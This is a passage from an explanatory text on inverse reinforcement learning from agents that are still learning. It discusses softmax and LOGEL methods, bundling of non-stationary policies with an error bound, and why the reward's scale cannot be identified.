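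| How the learner improves | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule, as assumed | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer assumed a temperature of 0.7 instead of the true 0.3, so the method tolerates some error in this value. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed score and 1 is its last, the observer scored about 1.4 to 1.5 on three simulated robot tasks and −0.99 on a fourth, which used a hopping robot. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the hopping robot fell so often early in its training that the observer mistook lying on the ground for something rewarding. The observer trained for two million further steps, so a score above 1 shows that the recovered reward is useful for training, but not that it is the true reward.

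LOGEL did better on the hopping robot and on a learner that follows the gradient. The softmax method failed to recover that learner's reward weights. We would expect this, since each method assumes a particular kind of learning and works best when the learner learns that way.

### Policies that change while the observer records them

In the methods above, the observer knows which recordings come from the same policy. A learner that updates after every run provides only one recording per policy, which is too little to estimate that policy well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) bundle B successive recordings and fit a single policy to all of them.

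A larger bundle reduces the sampling error, but the policies in it differ more. The bound on the squared error is

4γ(B − 1)η/(1 − γ) + 4 log(M/δ)/(BT) + 2η²(B − 1)²,

where η is the largest change between successive policies, T is the number of actions in a recording, M is the number of candidate policies, and δ is a chosen failure probability. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.0001, T = 100 and a logarithm of 10, the bound falls from 0.4 for a single recording to about 0.07 for a bundle of 11, and then rises again. If η is 0.01, any bundling makes the bound worse.

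Sivakumar and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward from the differences between the fitted policies, so they don't have to choose features in advance. They assume that the learner's step size is small and that the observer knows it.

The fitted policy may have different parameters from the learner's. This is a serious problem because the size and direction of a gradient step depend on the parameters. Suppose the learner in the three-state example uses a softmax parameter and currently takes the demonstrator's action 90% of the time. A step changes this probability by only about 0.8% as much as it would if the learner adjusted the probability directly. An observer who assumes direct adjustment would estimate r(2) − r(3) as 0.004 instead of 0.5. The factor depends on the current probabilities, so with several states the mistake also distorts the relative sizes of the rewards.

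### How the scale gets lost

Doubling the reward doubles every gradient, and halving the step size cancels the effect, so an observer who doesn't know the step size can't distinguish rewards of (0, 1, 0.5) from rewards of (0, 2, 1). This is why the Langevin methods return βR(θ) with an unknown β, and why Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones. At an optimum, the gradient is zero under both rewards, so even knowing the step size doesn't help.

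If the step size is unknown but constant, we lose only the scale of the reward. The two equations for the controller still give a ratio of 3 to 1, and the two gradients in the three-state world still give r(3) = 0.5 if we set r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1.

The observer can lose more information when the step size changes in an unknown way. With a single parameter, the observer can explain any two steps in the same direction by choosing a suitable step size for each, so only the direction is informative. If θ rises, the observer learns only that r(2) is greater than r(3), which is again an inequality. With several parameters, the direction of a step still gives the relative sizes of the gradient's components, and LOGEL relies on this when it must estimate the step sizes.

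The scale doesn't affect which policy is best for the recovered reward alone. It matters to an observer who wants to add another reward, such as a bonus for saving fuel, and needs to know how much the agent would give up for it.

The table compares Ng and Russell's setting with the two ways of using a learner's gradients.

| | Optimal actions | Gradients, for the total reward | Gradients, for state rewards or feature weights |
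|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Ng and Russell | Krishnamurthy and Yin | Ramponi and colleagues |
| What the observer sees | The demonstrator's action in every state | Successive values of θ | Successive policies, or recordings of each |
| What the observer knows | Transition probabilities and γ | The density of starting points, in the basic version | The features, γ, and either the transitions or enough recordings to estimate gradients |
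| What the observer assumes | Every action is optimal | Small gradient steps, with restarts that cover the space | Gradient steps in parameters of a known form |
| What the method returns | A set of rewards for each state, defined by inequalities | βR(θ), up to a constant | Rewards or weights, without their scale if the step size is unknown |
| How it fails | One mistake can exclude the true reward, and empty rewards always fit | The result doesn't carry over to new transitions, and sampling is slow with many parameters | The gradient vanishes at the optimum, or the features or policy parameters are wrong |
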